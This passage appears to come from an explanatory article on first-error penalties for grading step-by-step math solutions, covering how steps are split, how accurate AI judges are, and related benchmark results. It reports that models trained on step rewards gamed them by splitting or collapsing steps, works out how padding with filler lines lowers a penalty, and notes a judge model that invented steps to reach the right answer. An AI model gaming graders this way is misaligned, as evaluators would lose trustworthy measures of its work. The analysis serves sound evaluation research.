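A now beats B on two of the scores. If B's solver writes the same four lines, B leads again, by 8.7 to 8.3 on the average with the linear penalty and by 0.74 to 0.64 on the GeoLaux score. A fair comparison needs the same splitting rule for every solution, but the models in ReasoningMath-Plus number their own steps and those in GeoLaux present their own. Fu and colleagues define a step as a "because–therefore" pair and used this definition to divide the reference solutions.

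The same rule for counting steps can affect models differently. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) split every model's solutions at blank lines, and the share it had to exclude ranged from 0% to 14% across four models. The instructions asked for each step on its own line but didn't mention blank lines, so a model that followed them exactly could produce a whole solution that counted as one step. Under the linear rule, such a solution would lose the full point for any error.

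*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) notes that the field has no principled way to decide where a step begins and ends, and that a badly placed boundary can make valid work look wrong.

### Counting from the start or as a share of the whole

Splitting affects the absolute step numbers in HCRS differently from the relative positions in the linear rule and GeoLaux.

If a solver splits every step in two, the error's relative position hardly changes. The fraction of A's steps that come before the error stays at 1/6 if the error is in the first half of the old step, and rises to 1/4 if it is in the second half. But the error's step number roughly doubles, from 2 to 3 or 4 for A and from 5 to 9 or 10 for B. With the invented hazards that were highest at steps 3 to 5, B's HCRS deduction would fall from 1.4 points to zero.

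Extra steps after the mistake have the opposite effect. If A's solver adds three correct lines at the end, the mistake is still at step 2, but the linear penalty rises from 0.83 to 0.89.

Comparisons between models have the same problem. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of Olympiad physics problems, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 first loses marks at step 2.48 on average and GPT-4o at step 1.57. The gap probably reflects a real difference in ability, but a model that writes shorter steps would also get a higher average. The average is also not enough to determine which model is better, since Grok 4.2 had a similar average to Claude Opus 4.6 but completed about 30% more problems.

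### How much padding would it take?

If a solver adds *m* correct lines before the first error, the linear penalty becomes

$$P = \frac{N-k+1}{N+m}$$

For Solution A this is 5/(6 + *m*). Adding nine lines that restate the question would lower A's penalty to 0.33, the same as B's, and the penalty approaches zero as more such lines are added.

Models can learn this kind of trick in training. VPPO, for example, had to guard against short steps. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found that some models trained on step-based rewards split simple operations into many small steps, while others collapsed the whole solution into one. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a reward calculation that penalized longer responses more heavily, which pushed the model towards one-step answers. Training can therefore increase or decrease the number of steps, depending on the reward.

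A grader could refuse credit for steps that add nothing. When ReasoningMath-Plus scores without reference steps, its judge is already instructed to check whether each step is necessary. But the judge can only label a step 1 or 0. If it labels an unnecessary but harmless opening line 0, that line becomes the first error, and HCRS deducts the full 5 points.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a third label. It labels the steps of AI agents that use tools as helpful, neutral or harmful, and counts only a harmful step as the first error. Restating the question would be neutral, so it would neither set *k* nor count as progress. However, judges found neutral steps the hardest to recognize and often labelled them helpful.

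### Fixed reference steps and length penalties

Another remedy is to measure position against a reference solution. Solution A's slip then comes at reference step 2 of 6, however many lines the solver writes. This works well when the solver uses the same method as the reference, but less well otherwise.

*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) contains a good example. A space station has 72 rooms in three identical cylinders, each with 12 bedrooms, 7 bathrooms and some kitchens, and the question asks for the total number of kitchens. The reference solution finds 24 rooms per cylinder, then 5 kitchens per cylinder, then 15 kitchens in total. The student instead calls the number of kitchens per cylinder *x*, correctly solves 3(19 + *x*) = 72, and gives 5 as the total.

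Counted in the student's own steps, the error is at step 6 of 6, so the linear penalty is 0.17. Counted in reference steps, it is at step 3 of 3, so the penalty is 0.33. But the student never writes down 24 rooms, the first reference result, so a grader who looks for each reference result in turn would deduct the full point.

A completely correct solution by the student's method could score even lower under HCRS. The corrected version has seven steps, more than twice as many as the reference, so it would lose the maximum 3 points for length. The judge that Zheng and colleagues use looks for the reference's intermediate results, so it could also mark the first step wrong for not reaching 24. The solution would then lose another 5 points and end up with 0.6 out of 10.

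The length penalty stops padding. If Solution A is written in nine steps instead of six, its first-error penalty shrinks by 0.6 points (with a constant hazard), but it loses 3 points for length, and its score falls from 3.5 to 1.7. An honest solver who prefers short steps would lose just as much.

GeoLaux is more lenient. Its judge sees the reference solution but doesn't match steps against it, so a solver isn't penalized for using coordinates instead of the expected construction. But the solver still controls the number of steps.

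Srivatsa and colleagues suggest a compromise for locating the error. A model rewrites the reference solution to follow the student's method, changing as little as possible, then compares the rewritten solution with the student's. For the space station, the two match for the first five steps and differ at the sixth, which makes the mistake easy to see.

### What happens when the judge picks the wrong step

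Even with perfect step boundaries, the judge can place *k* wrongly. If it puts the first error *d* steps too late, the linear penalty changes by

$$P(k+d) - P(k) = -\frac{d}{N}$$

A one-step mistake therefore changes the penalty by 0.17 in a six-step solution and by 0.04 in a 24-step one.

Missing an early error and finding only a later one always lowers the linear penalty. Suppose one solver makes both A's slip at step 2 and B's slip at step 5. A judge who misses the first slip would deduct 0.33 instead of 0.83, the same position penalty B gets for one mistake. If the judge misses both, there is no penalty. Missing a solver's only error distorts the penalty most when the error is early, removing a whole point at step 1 but only 0.17 at step 6.

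Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that a judge who checks each step only against the earlier ones can place an error too late, by accepting a plausible mistake and then rejecting a later step where its consequences appear. Their method also checks whether each step supports the next one. Where the two checks disagree, it splits the steps more finely, because a long step can contain several operations.

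Srivatsa and colleagues found that models placed misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, and missing or extra quantities slightly too early. The models showed no clear bias in either direction when locating calculation errors. A first-error penalty would therefore tend to be too lenient on misunderstandings, which can spoil a whole solution.

Under HCRS with a constant hazard, placing an error one step off changes the deduction by only 0.2 points. A false alarm has a much larger effect, because a flawless six-step solution would lose at least 4 points.

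### How often do judges find the first error?

Srivatsa and colleagues tested six models on 1,002 student attempts at grade-school problems, averaging about 6 steps, and on 2,077 solutions to harder problems, averaging about 13 steps. Every solution contained an error. The table shows the share of solutions where the model correctly identified the first wrong step.

| Exact first error found, % | No reference | Reference solution | Reference rewritten in the student's method |
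|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o, harder | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, grade-school | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, harder | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, grade-school | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math, harder | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The reference solution helped most models, and the rewritten version usually helped more. Qwen2.5-72B-Math was the exception, even though it is good at solving these problems. When it rewrote a solution, it often left the student's mistake in place and invented later steps to reach the right answer. Across models, solving a problem correctly was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution.

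These models are now old. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, eight judges, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read 107 flawed solutions to much harder questions, with and without the correct final answer.

| Where the judges placed the first error | Without the answer, % | With the answer, % | Linear penalty would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right step | 26.1 | 37.9 | right |
| Too late | 20.9 | 34.7 | too low |
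| No error found | 38.3 | 16.5 | zero |
| Too early | 14.7 | 11.0 | too high |

Knowing the answer helped the judges catch errors they had missed, but they mostly placed those errors at too late a step. With the answer, the penalty would be too low or zero in 51% of the solutions and too high in only 11%, so these penalty errors wouldn't cancel out in an average. The judges also flagged errors in about a third of the correct solutions without the answer and a quarter with it.

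Physicists also had trouble agreeing on where an error occurred. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 43% of the time and were within one step of each other 64% of the time. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible readings of the same solution.

Giving the judge a reference answer can also mislead it if that answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues found defective reference answers in 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. When they deliberately gave judges a wrong answer alongside a correct solution, the judges raised many new false alarms about the solution, and in 83% of these they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

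The best recent result is much more encouraging. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from *ProcessBench*, with the reference solution and answer available. The model found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, came within one step of it in 94, and found no error in 97 of 100 correct ones. These were grade-school and competition problems, so the physics results may still be a better guide to difficult work. But on ordinary mathematics with a good reference, how a solver divides the work into steps could now affect the penalty more than the judge's mistakes do.

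*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an error's position affects how well models judge solutions. GPT-4o planted errors in correct solutions to questions with images, most often at step 4. The models' scores for judging individual steps depended little on where the error was, and sometimes improved for later errors. Their scores for choosing the next correct step generally fell as errors came later. This is mild reassurance that judges aren't much worse at early errors, but a judge can label steps well overall and still miss the first error.

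### Why accurate step labels can still give the wrong *k*

Fu and colleagues checked their GeoLaux judge, o4-mini, by hand on a sample of 1,000 solutions. The judge labelled 97.2% of steps correctly with the reference solution and 94.9% without it. To locate the first error, at step *k*, it must label every earlier step as correct and step *k* as wrong. If it labels each step correctly with probability *a*, independently of the others, it finds the first error with probability $a^k$.

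| Chance of the right verdict | *a* = 97.2% | *a* = 94.9% |
|---|---|---|
| First error at step 2 | 94% | 90% |
| First error at step 5 | 87% | 77% |
| No error in 24 steps | 51% | 28% |

A judge's mistakes may cluster in difficult solutions, which would make these figures too pessimistic. But the calculation also assumes that the judge rejects wrong steps as reliably as it accepts right ones. Most steps in a good solution are right, so a judge can get a high score by accepting nearly everything. If only 5% of steps were wrong, a judge with 97.2% accuracy could still miss more than half of them.

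Fan and colleagues tested judges on 1,000 agent runs. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of runs.

### Checking a score before relying on it

The simplest check is to score every solution under two ways of splitting steps. The first could keep the solver's own steps, and the second could use the same program to split every solution into single calculations or inferences. If A beats B under one split and loses under the other, as in the pens problem, the penalty is measuring how the solution is laid out.

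The grader should also report how uncertain *k* is. Suppose that, of five judge runs on Solution A, three place the error at step 2, one places it at step 3, and one finds no error. The average linear penalty is 0.63, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Reporting the average and range is more informative than reporting only 0.83, the penalty for the most common verdict.

Human checks on a sample can show whether the judge is biased. *Cliff* (2026) measures how many sentences separate the human's first error from the judge's, but ignores which came first. Srivatsa and colleagues keep the sign of the difference and divide by the number of steps. This suits the linear rule because the result is exactly the amount by which the penalty is too low.

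*FaithSieve* (2026) separately reports how often a judge recognizes a flawed proof and how often it finds the exact step. HCRS with a constant hazard depends mainly on recognizing flawed proofs, while the linear rule depends more on finding the exact step. The comparison should also include the simple strategy of always guessing the first step. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which records AI agents doing scientific tasks, this strategy would find 68.1% of first errors, partly because of how the test software starts each run.

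The grader should recalculate the model rankings under each split and each plausible *k*. In the HCRS results, only 0.20 points separate first place from third. With a constant hazard, moving the first error by one step in every solution would change a model's score by the same amount. Models that swap places under such small changes should share a rank.
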